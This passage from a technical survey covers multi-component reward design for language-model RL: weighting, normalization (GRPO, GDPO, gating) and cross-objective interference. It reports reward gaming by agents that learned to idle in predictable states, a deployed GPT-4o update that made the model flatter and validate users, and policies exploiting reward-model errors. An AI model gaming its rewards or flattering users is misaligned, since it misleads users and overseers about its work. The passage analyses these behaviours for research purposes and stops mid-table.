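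When the developer adds the components with equal weights, the independent sound parts partly cancel, and their total variance is n. The flaw is the same in every component, so it adds up to 0.3n, with a variance of 0.09n². Its share of the composite's variance is

0.09n² / (n + 0.09n²) = 0.09n / (1 + 0.09n)

The flaw accounts for 8% of the total with one component, 21% with three, 45% with nine, and more than half from twelve on. Averaging instead of summing doesn't change these shares, because it shrinks the flaw and the rest by the same factor.

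The effect on training follows from the exponential tilt. If the scores are jointly normal, then at a given KL divergence from the starting model, the average of any property Q moves by

σ_Q · corr(S, Q) · √(2·KL)

where σ_Q is the standard deviation of Q on the starting model's outputs. The flaw's correlation with the composite is the square root of its share of the variance, so it rises from 0.29 with one component to 0.67 with nine. A policy trained on nine components therefore moves about 2.3 times as far toward the flaw as one trained on a single component and kept equally close to the starting model.

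The example assumes equal weights, a flaw of the same size and direction in every component, and unrelated sound parts. If the sound parts correlated at 0.5, the flaw's share with nine components would be only 14%. Biases in opposite directions, such as older reward models' preference for long answers and newer ones' preference for short answers, would partly cancel. When developers choose components to measure distinct qualities, the assumption they come closest to meeting is that the sound parts are unrelated. The better they separate those qualities, the larger a shared flaw's share of the combined score becomes.

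### Three meanings of a weight

The algebra can't determine which weights are correct, because developers can mean different things by a weight. Olaleye and colleagues distinguish three readings.

A weight can set how much each point of the raw reward counts. If helpfulness has a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of 1, one point of helpfulness counts as much as two points of brevity. The goal is then the weighted sum of the average rewards, and the weights need no correction for correlation between the rewards.

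A weight can also apply to the decorrelated component that most resembles each reward. Olaleye and colleagues adopt this reading, arguing that a weight of 0.3 on length should not grow merely because length correlates with accuracy. Under this reading, a developer whitens the rewards before adding them, which is equivalent to applying the weights Σ^(−1/2)w to the original rewards.

Finally, a weight can be a target for the covariance between a component and the total, which requires the weights Σ^(−1)w. Olaleye and colleagues mention this reading but don't pursue it. The readings give the following weights for the three components in the first example.

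| Meaning of the weights 1, 1, 1 | Weights to apply | Covariances with the sum | Pair's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of raw rewards | 1, 1, 1 | 1.8, 1.8, 1 | 78% |
| Weights on decorrelated components | 0.75, 0.75, 1 | 1.34, 1.34, 1 | 67% |
| Target covariances | 0.56, 0.56, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 53% |

The three readings of the chosen weights differ most when two reward models are near-duplicates. As the correlation between the two models approaches 1, the sum of their applied weights approaches 2 if the chosen weights are read as prices, 1.41 if they are read as weights on decorrelated components, and 1 if they are read as target covariances. A developer who had accidentally included the same reward model twice would want a total of 1, so decorrelation would correct only part of the mistake.

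Choosing weights to meet target covariances can make a weight negative when the targets are unequal. Suppose the targets are 1 and 0.5 and the components correlate at 0.8. The weights that meet these targets are 1.67 and −0.83. The first component alone gives the second a covariance of 1.33 with the combined reward, so the second must be penalized directly to bring that down to 0.5. Decorrelation can also produce negative weights, but only at higher correlations.

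### When overlap is an error

If the weights are read as setting how much reward each property earns, overlap is an error exactly when the components together give a property more or less reward per unit than the developer thinks it is worth. If component k has weight w_k and gives L_km points for each unit of property m, the composite gives the sum of w_k·L_km over all the components. The developer can compare that sum with the value they place on the property without using any correlations.

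Suppose a factual mistake loses one point on helpfulness and one on correctness. If the developer thinks accuracy deserves two points, the combined reward is right and the overlap is intended emphasis. But if they chose each weight as if the other component did not exist, the penalty is twice what they intended. When components share a flaw that makes them reward something worthless, any reward for it is an error, and each component with the flaw adds to that error.

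Two components can also correlate without rewarding the same property. Strong models tend to write answers that are both correct and well organized, so accurate scores for the two qualities could correlate at 0.9 with no double counting. But the nine components with a common flaw correlated at only 0.08. A correlation matrix can suggest where to look for double counting, but finding it requires knowing what each component responds to.

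If the developer adjusted the weights by trial and error until the trained model behaved well, the weights already allow for the overlap, and correcting for it again would overcorrect.

### Double counting in composite indicators

Statisticians met the same double-counting problem in indexes that rank countries and universities. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains that if two indicators with weights w₁ and w₂ measure a single dimension, that dimension has a weight of w₁ + w₂. Index builders have often responded by choosing indicators with low correlations or by reducing the weights of correlated ones.

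The handbook warns against doing this on statistical grounds alone. In an index of countries' readiness for electronic business, the share of firms that used the internet and the share that had a website correlated at 0.88 in 2003. The two might still describe different aspects of adoption and each deserve full weight. Index builders therefore need to examine what each indicator adds to the concept they want to measure, as well as how it correlates with the others.

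Double counting can also come from how indicators are grouped. When all indicators have equal weight, the dimension with the most indicators has the most influence. For example, a rubric with five equally weighted criteria about accuracy and one about tone gives accuracy five times the total weight of tone. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) considers a requirement that appears in r criteria when training ignores each criterion at random with probability f. The requirement disappears from the reward only if all r criteria are ignored, which happens with probability f^r. With r = 3 and f = 0.5, it stays in the reward seven times out of eight.

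*MatrixReward* (2026) gives highly correlated criteria lower weights because each contributes less distinct information. It combines these weights with separate importance weights, because a criterion that overlaps with others in telling answers apart can still matter a great deal to the user.

Paruolo and colleagues studied how much an indicator's influence on an index differs from its weight. They define influence as the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if the indicator were held fixed. When the relationship is linear, this equals the squared correlation between the indicator and the index. In one of their examples, a dean rates professors by giving equal weight to standardized scores for publications, teaching and administrative work. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 and publications are independent of both, teaching and administration each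 have an influence of 0.66, while publications have an influence of 0.23. Teaching therefore has almost three times as much influence as publications, despite their equal weights.

They found a different pattern in the 2009 Human Development Index, the United Nations' ranking of countries by health, education and income. Its four indicators correlate at 0.70 to 0.81.

| Indicator | Nominal weight | Variance removed by fixing it |
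|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 33% | 80% |
| Adult literacy | 22% | 78% |
| School enrolment | 11% | 81% |
| Income per person | 33% | 84% |

Enrolment has a third of the weight of life expectancy but about the same influence. The indicators rank countries so similarly that Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic".

They then asked which weights would give each indicator its intended influence. The solution is a form of the target-covariance formula Σ^(−1)w. For four of the five indexes they tested, the solution included at least one negative weight, so no set of positive weights could give the indicators their intended influence.

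Paruolo and colleagues and the OECD handbook both describe the weights in a sum as rates of exchange between its components. The distinction between this rate and a weight's influence on the ranking matters more for a reward than for an index. Enrolment's weight barely affects the ranking of 142 existing countries. But if a policy could raise enrolment without changing the other components, that weight would determine how much reward the policy received for doing so.

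### Why equal weights often do well

A developer who doesn't know the right weights might make them equal. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes gives evidence that this often works for prediction. In one dataset, researchers predicted the grades of 90 graduate students from ten measures, including test scores and peer ratings. With equal weights, the predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.60. Weights fitted by regression reached 0.57 on new cases, though the best possible weights for the same data would have reached 0.69.

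Equal weights also did better at predicting how faculty would later rate students, with a correlation of 0.48 compared with 0.38 for regression. They did worse at separating neurosis from psychosis in 861 psychiatric patients, where the correlations were 0.34 for equal weights and 0.46 for regression. That dataset had far more cases per predictor, and Dawes notes that fitted weights need perhaps 15 or 20 cases per predictor to outperform equal ones.

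One reason for this success is that adding predictors averages out their separate errors. Dawes gives a general formula. If M standardized predictors each correlate at r with the target and at ρ with one another, it says that their sum correlates with the target at

r · √( M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ) )

If four predictors each have a correlation of 0.5 with the target, their sum has a correlation of 0.76 with it when the correlation between predictors (ρ) is 0.25, but only 0.54 when ρ is 0.8. Overlap reduces the benefit of adding predictors, although the sum never does worse than a typical predictor.

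The other reason is that different positive weights produce similar rankings. Dawes points out that X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 even when X and Y are unrelated. If X and Y correlate at 0.8, the sums correlate at 0.98. Overlap therefore changes each component's share of the variance but makes the choice of weights less important for ranking. This is also why the weights in the Human Development Index have so little effect.

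The argument requires standardized predictors, each scored so that a higher value goes with a better outcome whatever the other values are. Under those conditions equal weights also do fairly well for AI judges. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o choose the better of two answers by checking a list of criteria. On 350 pairs from the JudgeBench test, GPT-4o was right 70.0% of the time with equal weights, 72.4% with weights chosen by a language model, and 73.3% with weights corrected for correlation. On about 10,000 human preferences, the figures were 71.2%, 72.6% and 73.7%. The correction improved accuracy over equal weights by at most 3.3 percentage points.

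### Equal weights once a policy optimizes the sum

Dawes's evidence concerns judgements about existing cases, such as which applicants to admit, but a policy in training produces new outputs in response to the formula. Dawes's result still holds if the scores are jointly normal, because the gain in real quality at a given KL divergence is then proportional to corr(S, Q). If equal weights correlate with quality at 0.48 and the best weights would reach 0.54, equal weights give 89% of the possible improvement. Light training that stays close to the starting model may approximate this case.

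Weights that barely change how the starting model's answers are ranked can still matter if the policy learns to separate components that used to move together. Suppose X and Y correlate at 0.8 in the starting model's answers, but the policy learns that it can divide ten units of space between them, with each unit adding one point to either X or Y. Training on X + 2Y puts all ten units into Y, and training on 2X + Y puts all ten into X. If the developer really values 2X + Y, the first policy scores 10 of a possible 20 points, although the two formulas ranked the original answers almost identically. Equal weights would reward every division equally, so the policy could score anywhere from 10 to 20 on the developer's formula.

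A higher score on a component can also stop meaning a better response, as eventually happened with word count in Kim and Seo's experiment. Dawes's formula uses correlations from a fixed set of cases, so it can't be used to find the point where this happens.

Olaleye and colleagues' math experiment shows how quickly the correlation between two rewards can change. One reward was for a correct answer and the other for a correct answer in the requested format. After ten steps, the two correlated at about 0.96 to 0.98, depending on the method. In runs with positive weights on both, the model learned to format all its correct answers, and by step 50 the rewards were identical. In the other runs, correcting for correlation had the side effect of giving the format reward a negative weight. The model learned to give correct answers without the format, and the correlation fell to 0.41 by step 50 and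 0.19 by step 500.

The two rewards therefore moved together when the model could earn both at once, and diverged when it gained by giving one up. This suggests that equal weights are safer for components that can improve together than for ones that compete for space or effort. However, the experiment used two written rules, one of which implied the other, and the rewards diverged because of a negative weight. Reward models that compete under positive weights could behave differently. To settle the question, one could train policies on equal and on fitted weights and compare their reference scores as the policies move away from the starting model.

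## How scale, normalization and difficulty change the weights

Even when component rewards don't overlap, their nominal weights may not reflect their influence on the sum. The calculations in the previous section gave every component a variance of 1, but raw scores vary by very different amounts. Suppose the helpfulness scores for a prompt's answers have a standard deviation of 2, the safety scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the two are uncorrelated. If each has a weight of 1, helpfulness contributes 99% of the variance of the sum. The developer would have to give safety a weight of 10 to make the shares equal.

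The gaps between a Bradley-Terry model's scores reflect how reliably judges agreed. A model trained on clear-cut comparisons therefore tends to have a wider spread of scores than one trained on close calls, regardless of which quality matters more. A written rule has whatever range its author chose. Training algorithms then rescale all these scores in ways that change the weights again.

### Normalizing the sum or each component

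GRPO adds the component rewards first and then normalizes the total within each group of outputs for the same prompt. Liu and colleagues proposed reversing the order in Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which normalizes each component within the group and then adds. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had already reweighted rewards by their variances so that all of them would contribute evenly. The two advantages are

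GRPO: A = Σ w_k (r_k − mean of r_k) / σ_S(x)

GDPO: A = Σ w_k (r_k − mean of r_k) / σ_k(x)

Here σ_k(x) is the standard deviation of component k over the outputs for prompt x, and σ_S(x) is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over the same outputs. GDPO then normalizes the results again over the whole training batch so that adding components doesn't enlarge the updates. Before that last step, the weights are as follows.

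| Method | Weight on one raw point | Weight on one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | w_k / σ_S | w_k σ_k / σ_S |
| GDPO | w_k / σ_k | w_k |

GRPO preserves the developer's exchange rates between raw points, and GDPO preserves them between standard deviations.

Liu and colleagues motivate GDPO with a small example. A model writes two outputs for a prompt, and each output receives two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The outputs' total rewards are 0 and 1 in one group, and 0 and 2 in another. GRPO gives both groups the advantages −0.71 and +0.71, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. GDPO gives −0.71 and +0.71 in the first group but −1.41 and +1.41 in the second, where the better output earns both rewards. Liu and colleagues argue that the second group should have the stronger effect on training.

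They also describe a group of three outputs in which one reward is 1, 1, 0 and the other is 0, 0, 1. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three outputs zero advantage, although they write that the advantages are nonzero. The second reward is 1 minus the first, so the normalized scores are exact opposites and cancel, as they do under GRPO.

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to caption images, extends the argument to continuous rewards. It proves that under GRPO, with the other outputs held fixed, any two combinations of scores with the same total produce the same advantage. This is a defect only under some interpretations of the weights. If the developer intends a point of precision to make up for a lost point of recall, two captions with equal totals *should* count equally.

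### When the main reward is the same for every output

Often every output in a group gets the same score on the main reward, for instance because every attempt at a hard task failed. Only the minor reward then varies, and GRPO's advantage becomes

A = w (r − mean of r) / (w σ) = (r − mean of r) / σ

The weight w cancels, so a minor reward with a weight of 0.01 affects the group as much as one with a weight of 1, provided the constant that implementations add to the denominator is negligible. Such groups can be common. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time and makes four attempts per group, all four fail in 66% of groups.

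*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how much damage dividing by the standard deviation can do. Wang trained language models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with 10 points for success and a small extra reward, at most 0.1 points per attempt, for predicting the next observation. In runs with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the final success rate was always 1% or lower. The agents had learned to stay in situations they could predict. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of a matched baseline.

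The setup made the amplification unusually strong. Wang's software normalized over every step of the four attempts, up to about 200 scores, so a single advantage could be as large as 14. Normalizing over four whole attempts would have limited it to 1.5. A penalty for invalid actions also varied within the groups, so the cancellation wasn't exact, but the baseline runs had the same penalty and didn't collapse.

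In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in models that generate several tokens at once. They rewarded both correctness and speed, but the speed reward dominated whenever all the answers to a prompt were wrong. To fix this, they discarded those prompts and sampled new ones.

In these groups, GDPO instead multiplies the minor reward's normalized score by w, while the constant main reward contributes nothing. The weight therefore still scales the minor reward's influence relative to groups where the main reward varies. This works only if the developer applies the weight after normalization, because GDPO's normalization also cancels any coefficient written into the reward itself.

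### When a component barely varies

GDPO's weight on a raw point, w_k / σ_k(x), grows as the outputs' scores on that reward become more alike. If the reward is either 0 or 1 and a share p of the outputs score 1, the standard deviation σ is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 when half of the outputs score 1 and 0.24 when 15 out of 16 do.

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a math problem. Eight are right, and one of those eight exceeds a length limit. Correctness and length each have a weight of 1.

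| Answer | Number | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, within the limit | 7 | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Right, too long | 1 | −0.88 | −2.87 |
| Wrong, within the limit | 8 | −0.88 | −0.74 |

GRPO treats the long right answer like a wrong one. GDPO distinguishes them, but it discourages the right answer almost four times as strongly as the wrong one. Its finer distinctions here give more weight to the component that the model already satisfies almost every time.

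When a trained reward model's scores barely vary, much of the remaining variation may be noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that when noisy rewards are divided by their standard deviation, the error in a prompt's update has a lower bound inversely proportional to the reward's variance. The proof covers a single reward under GRPO. GDPO performs the same division for each component, so a safety model that gives 16 harmless answers nearly identical scores could still contribute as much to the update as a helpfulness model whose scores differ widely.

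### GDPO's experiments

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, where a model picks the right software function and fills in its arguments. They trained Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four outputs per prompt. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. They tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard and averaged the results over five runs.

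| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the division by σ_S | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

The run without the division never learned the format, which Liu and colleagues attribute to instability. Another explanation follows from the cancellation of weights. Removing the division doesn't change the ratio between the two rewards within each group. But when all four outputs are equally correct, the division scales a difference in format up to full strength. Without it, that difference stays small compared with correctness scores, which have a range of 6. The models trained with the division may therefore have learned the format because of the same amplification that ruined Wang's agents.

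In the next experiment, Liu and colleagues trained three models on competition mathematics for 500 steps, with 16 answers per problem. Each answer could earn one reward for being correct and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They then measured accuracy and the share of answers over the limit on problems from AIME, a difficult US high-school competition.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
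|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8% (91.5% too long) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures for all three models. But the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so the 2.9-point difference for the 7B model amounts to less than one problem. Over five mathematics tests, the 7B model averaged 68.8% with GDPO and 68.3% with GRPO. The clearest difference was in the 1.5B model's training, where the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps with GRPO but kept rising with GDPO.

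With three rewards on programming problems, programs from the two methods passed similar shares of the tests. But GDPO's programs crashed less often, and fewer of its answers exceeded the length limit.

### Why an easy reward resists a lower weight

In the mathematics runs, both methods reached an almost perfect length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. A length limit is easier to satisfy than correctness because the model only has to stop sooner. To see whether weights could restore the intended priority, Liu and colleagues kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight for the 7B model.

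| Weight on length | GRPO: AIME accuracy (too long) | GDPO: AIME accuracy (too long) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| 0.75 | 51.2% (2.5%) | 54.4% (1.5%) |
| 0.5 | 52.1% (2.3%) | 53.8% (0.8%) |
| 0.25 | 53.3% (4.9%) | 54.7% (3.9%) |

Halving the weight on length barely changed how often answers were too long. Accuracy rose somewhat, but even at a quarter of the original weight, fewer than 5% of answers exceeded the limit, compared with 85.6% before training.

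Part of the reason is that a weight matters only where the model has to choose between rewards. If the model can shorten most answers without making them wrong, any positive weight on length eventually leads to short answers. On the hardest problems, where every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO cancels the weight on length. Under GDPO, dividing by σ_k counteracts a low weight on length. In the example with 16 answers, the length reward has a standard deviation of 0.24, so at a weight of 0.5 a point of length is still worth 2.1, slightly more than the 2.0 for a point of correctness. At a weight of 0.25, it is worth about half as much as a point of correctness.

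### Gated rewards

A gated reward gives an output credit for one component only if another component reaches a threshold t:

r̃_k = r_k if r_l ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

Liu and colleagues gated the length reward on correctness, so a short answer earned it only if it was also right. With both weights at 1, a right answer earns 2 points if it is within the length limit and 1 if it is over, while a wrong answer earns nothing at any length. When every answer in a group is wrong, neither reward varies and the group has no effect on training, so the length reward can't dominate training.

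| 7B model on AIME | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary length reward | 50.2% (2.1% too long) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Gated length reward | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |

With GDPO, gating raised accuracy by 4.6 points, to slightly above the untrained model's 55.4%, but the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A developer who puts correctness first should expect this trade-off on hard problems. The weight on length also had more effect. As it fell from 1 to 0.25, the share of long answers under GRPO rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2%. Under GDPO, the share jumped to 31.9% at a weight of 0.75 and barely changed at lower weights, so the weight still didn't give smooth control over length.

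Gating also creates correlation between components that had none. Suppose a share p of answers are right, a share q are within the limit, and the two are independent. The correlation between correctness and the gated length reward is

ρ = √( q(1 − p) / (1 − pq) )

If half the answers are right and 90% are short enough, giving the length reward only to right answers raises its correlation with the correctness reward from 0 to 0.90. As q, the share of answers that are short enough, approaches 1, the gated reward becomes a second copy of the correctness reward. Right answers average 1.9 points with or without the gate, but the gate lowers the average for wrong answers from 0.9 to 0. This nearly doubles the gap between right and wrong answers, from 1 point to 1.9.

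This is deliberate double counting, and a developer who later corrected the weights for correlation would undo part of it. The extra emphasis on correctness probably doesn't explain the whole gain in accuracy, because the ungated GDPO run with a length weight of 0.5 also gave correctness twice the weight of length and reached only 53.8%.

The threshold can come from any measurement. Ye and colleagues give credit for a caption's language only if the caption's length falls within a set range relative to the length of a reference caption. They chose a gate over a gradual length penalty because the penalty could push captions towards the reference length too early in training.

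### Later tests of per-reward normalization

*What Broke & Why* reports that none of the four versions of GDPO tried on a tool-using agent beat a baseline that added the rewards but gated the minor ones behind correctness. The team concluded that normalizing every reward had diluted the correctness signal. With five uncorrelated, equally weighted components, correctness supplies only a fifth of the variance of the normalized sum. One version ran out of memory and another was unstable, so the comparison is weaker evidence about a well-tuned GDPO.

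*GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more systematic test on tool calling, with five runs per setting. One setting rewarded correctness and length, and the other also rewarded format. The figures are accuracy on the API-Bank test.

| Model | GRPO, two rewards | GDPO, two rewards | GRPO, three rewards | GDPO, three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 51.5% | 50.9% | 47.8% | 55.3% |
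| Qwen2.5 3B | 61.2% | 61.6% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 60.7% |

The standard deviations between runs ranged from 1 to 8 points, so the methods were about level with two rewards, and GDPO was level or ahead with three. Liu, Liu and colleagues argue that GDPO still has a weakness, because a positive advantage on one reward can cancel a negative one on another. Their method drops outputs whose advantages conflict. With two rewards, its stricter version improved accuracy by 1.3 to 1.7 points over the better of the other two methods, again within the variation between runs.

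Two other methods trade rewards off against each other at the same rates as GRPO. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *DVAO* that GDPO is sensitive to w_k / σ_k, and they multiply each weight by σ_k to cancel GDPO's division by σ_k. The result is the ordinary weighted sum divided by Σ w_k σ_k instead of σ_S. Within a group, this ranks outputs exactly as GRPO does, but the update is smaller when the components disagree. *CorrGRPO* also keeps the ordinary sum and divides it by the square root of the sum of all entries in the correlation matrix. This prevents a reward with a large scale from dominating the divisor, though such a reward can still dominate the sum.

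Jiang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics with a length limit. Average accuracy was 25.8% before training, 39.0% with summed rewards, 42.2% with DVAO and 13.4% with GDPO, although 97.8% of GDPO's answers met the limit. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. The magnified length reward may have contributed to GDPO's low accuracy but can't fully explain it, because a version that normalized each reward and skipped GDPO's final normalization over the batch reached 38.8%. In Liu and colleagues' earlier tool-calling runs, by contrast, training sometimes failed without that final step.

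In CorrGRPO's programming experiments, GRPO and GDPO averaged within 0.2 points of each other for the three smaller models, and GDPO led by 1.6 points for the 7B model. CorrGRPO scored highest at every size, beating GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points.

Like GRPO, DVAO and CorrGRPO assign the same advantages to outputs with total rewards of 0 and 1 as to outputs with total rewards of 0 and 2. Since each outperformed GDPO in its own experiments, this loss of detail may matter less than Liu and colleagues suggest, and the size of the updates may matter more.

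In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep GDPO's normalization and account for difficulty by multiplying each reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ. Here s is the reward's average, rescaled so that its minimum is 0 and its maximum is 1, and γ sets how strongly the weight falls as s rises. With γ at 1, a format reward that averages 0.95 keeps 5% of its weight, and a correctness reward that averages 0.4 keeps 60%. The researchers tested the method, SA-MRPO, by training a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on correctness and length, with two or three runs per method.

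| Method | Average accuracy on four mathematics tests | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 508 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SA-MRPO | 49.9% | 856 |

GDPO was more accurate than GRPO here, with much shorter answers. It also beat DVAO, contrary to Jiang and colleagues' result. SA-MRPO beat GDPO, but its answers were 76% longer, so its lead partly reflects a different balance between the two goals. But GRPO's answers were about as long as SA-MRPO's and far less accurate.

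The formula needs a known minimum and maximum for each reward. Rule-based rewards have both, but a Bradley-Terry model's scores have no upper limit, and their offset is arbitrary for each prompt. A developer would therefore need another way to tell when such a reward has little room left to increase.

Most of these experiments used written rules, but *GD2PO* also includes a test with two trained reward models, one for usefulness and one for harmlessness. GDPO averaged 5.60 overall and GRPO 5.43 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, while both averaged 5.76 on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The same reward models supplied the training rewards and the test scores, so some of the gain on Qwen could come from the policy exploiting the reward models' errors.

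*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used GDPO to train an image generator on two rewards with very different spreads, a case that suits GDPO well. One reward came from a Bradley-Terry preference model and the other from a checklist of whether the image matched the prompt. Training on either reward alone lowered the score on the other. Training on both with GDPO raised both scores, and faithfulness to the prompt rose more than in a run of the same length that rewarded faithfulness alone.

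## How one component drives another down during training

Scaling and normalization determine how strongly each component influences the policy. When components reward conflicting behavior, optimizing for one can lower another's score while the composite reward keeps rising. OpenAI described a likely case in 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions.

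### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that the company finished releasing on April 25 and began withdrawing three days later. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, adjustments to how the model used memory, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers, so the new reward probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

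Offline evaluations and a small user trial gave good results. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The explanation doesn't describe the primary signal, give the weight of any signal before or after the change, or report a training run that left out the user ratings. A shorter statement from the same week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says only that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the shift in the model's behavior came from the new reward rather than the other changes.

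The account fits two mechanisms, which could have occurred together. The new reward may have diluted the primary one, as happens when an algorithm divides the total reward by its standard deviation and an added component makes the total vary more. Or it may have rewarded the agreement that the primary signal penalized. For GPT-5, OpenAI later scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a separate reward component in training, according to the system card quoted in *gpt 5s are alive basic facts benchmarks and the model card*.

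### The local covariance law

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a condition for when training on a composite reward raises or lowers one of its components. They consider a single training step with the usual objective, except that the KL penalty is for moving away from the current policy p instead of the starting model. A step size η takes the place of 1/β, so the new policy p⁺ is proportional to p(y) · exp(η s(y)), where s is the composite score. When η is small, exp(ηs) is approximately 1 + ηs, which gives

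p⁺(y) ≈ p(y) · ( 1 + η (s(y) − s̄) )

Here s̄ is the average composite score under the current policy, so outputs that score above average become more likely. Multiplying both sides by a component's score r_m(y) and adding over all outputs gives the change in that component's average:

change in E[r_m] ≈ η · ( E[r_m s] − E[r_m] · s̄ ) = η · Cov(r_m, s)

The error is of order η². With many prompts, the change is η times the average of the covariances within each prompt, so a component rises if its covariance with the composite is positive and falls if it is negative. As with standardized components, the covariance in a weighted sum is the component's own term plus contributions from the other components, but here its own term is its weight times its variance. The component falls only if the other contributions are negative enough to outweigh that term, and smaller negative contributions are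 enough when its variance or weight is low.

The law also applies to properties that no component measures. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use it to predict when training makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. Suppose this agreement has a covariance of −0.2 with a primary reward and +0.3 with a reward based on user ratings. If the primary reward has a weight of 1, training reduces agreement when the weight on user ratings is below 0.67 and increases it when the weight is above 0.67. A modest change in one weight can therefore reverse the effect of training on agreement, without any change to either reward model.

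### How the sign can change

Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a model that can produce only two outputs. Suppose one is a long, correct solution and the other is a short, wrong one. Accuracy has a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 1.5, so the long solution scores 1 and the short one 1.5. The policy starts with an 80% chance of writing the long solution. The covariance between accuracy and the composite is

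0.8 × 0.2 × (1 − 0) × (1 − 1.5) = −0.08

With a step size of 0.4, the law predicts that accuracy will fall by 0.032. The exact tilt lowers it by 0.034, from 0.80 to 0.77. After ten such steps, accuracy has fallen to 0.35, and it keeps falling toward zero while the composite score rises at every step.

With only two outputs, the covariance keeps the same sign throughout training because the score gaps never change. With a third output, the sign can flip. Suppose that at the start of training the policy usually writes a long, wrong answer, which scores 0 on both components. The table shows how the policy changes as the step sizes add up.

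| Total of step sizes | Long, wrong | Long, correct | Short, wrong | Covariance of accuracy with composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% | +0.13 |
| 1 | 41% | 32% | 26% | +0.09 |
| 2 | 17% | 35% | 48% | −0.03 |
| 4 | 1% | 21% | 78% | −0.08 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 9% | 91% | −0.04 |

At first the correct solution scores well above the average output, so accuracy rises. Once the average score passes 1, the correct solution is below average and accuracy falls, even though the rewards and weights haven't changed. A developer who measured the covariance only at the start would conclude that the two components could improve together.

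The sign can also depend on how hard the developer optimizes. Shapira and colleagues prove an exact version of the law that holds for any amount of optimization. In this version, the direction depends on the covariance with exp(s/β) instead of s, which gives great weight to rare outputs with very high scores. Suppose half of a model's answers correct a mistaken user and always score 1. The other half agree with the user, and of these 95% score 0 and 5% score 4. Agreement has the lower average score, 0.2, so light training reduces it. With β at 2, the share of agreeing answers falls from 50% to 44%. Stronger optimization, with β at 1, gives the few answers that score 4 enough weight to raise the share to 58%. A short trial run could therefore show sycophancy falling under a reward that would increase it in a full run.

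### How often interference occurs

To measure interference, Lu and Jiang compared nine existing algorithms for combining objectives. Five work on the rewards, including a fixed weighted sum and a Lagrangian method, and four work on the gradients. The experiments used six datasets and models from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, but did not cover every combination. They counted a component as suffering interference if, after its peak, it fell by more than 15% of its observed range and by more than its usual fluctuations, while another component improved.

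On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, each answer could earn one point for accuracy, one for clarity and one for conciseness. Clarity required a marked final answer and visible steps. Conciseness required an answer shorter than the average of all training answers so far. Lu and Jiang ran the nine algorithms and their own method, COVER, on three small models. Of the 30 runs, 19 showed interference, and accuracy was the component that fell every time. Eighteen of those 19 runs were on the two Qwen2.5 models.

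Accuracy might have fallen simply because reinforcement learning is unstable, so they also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on each reward alone.

| Trained on | Final accuracy | Final clarity | Answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
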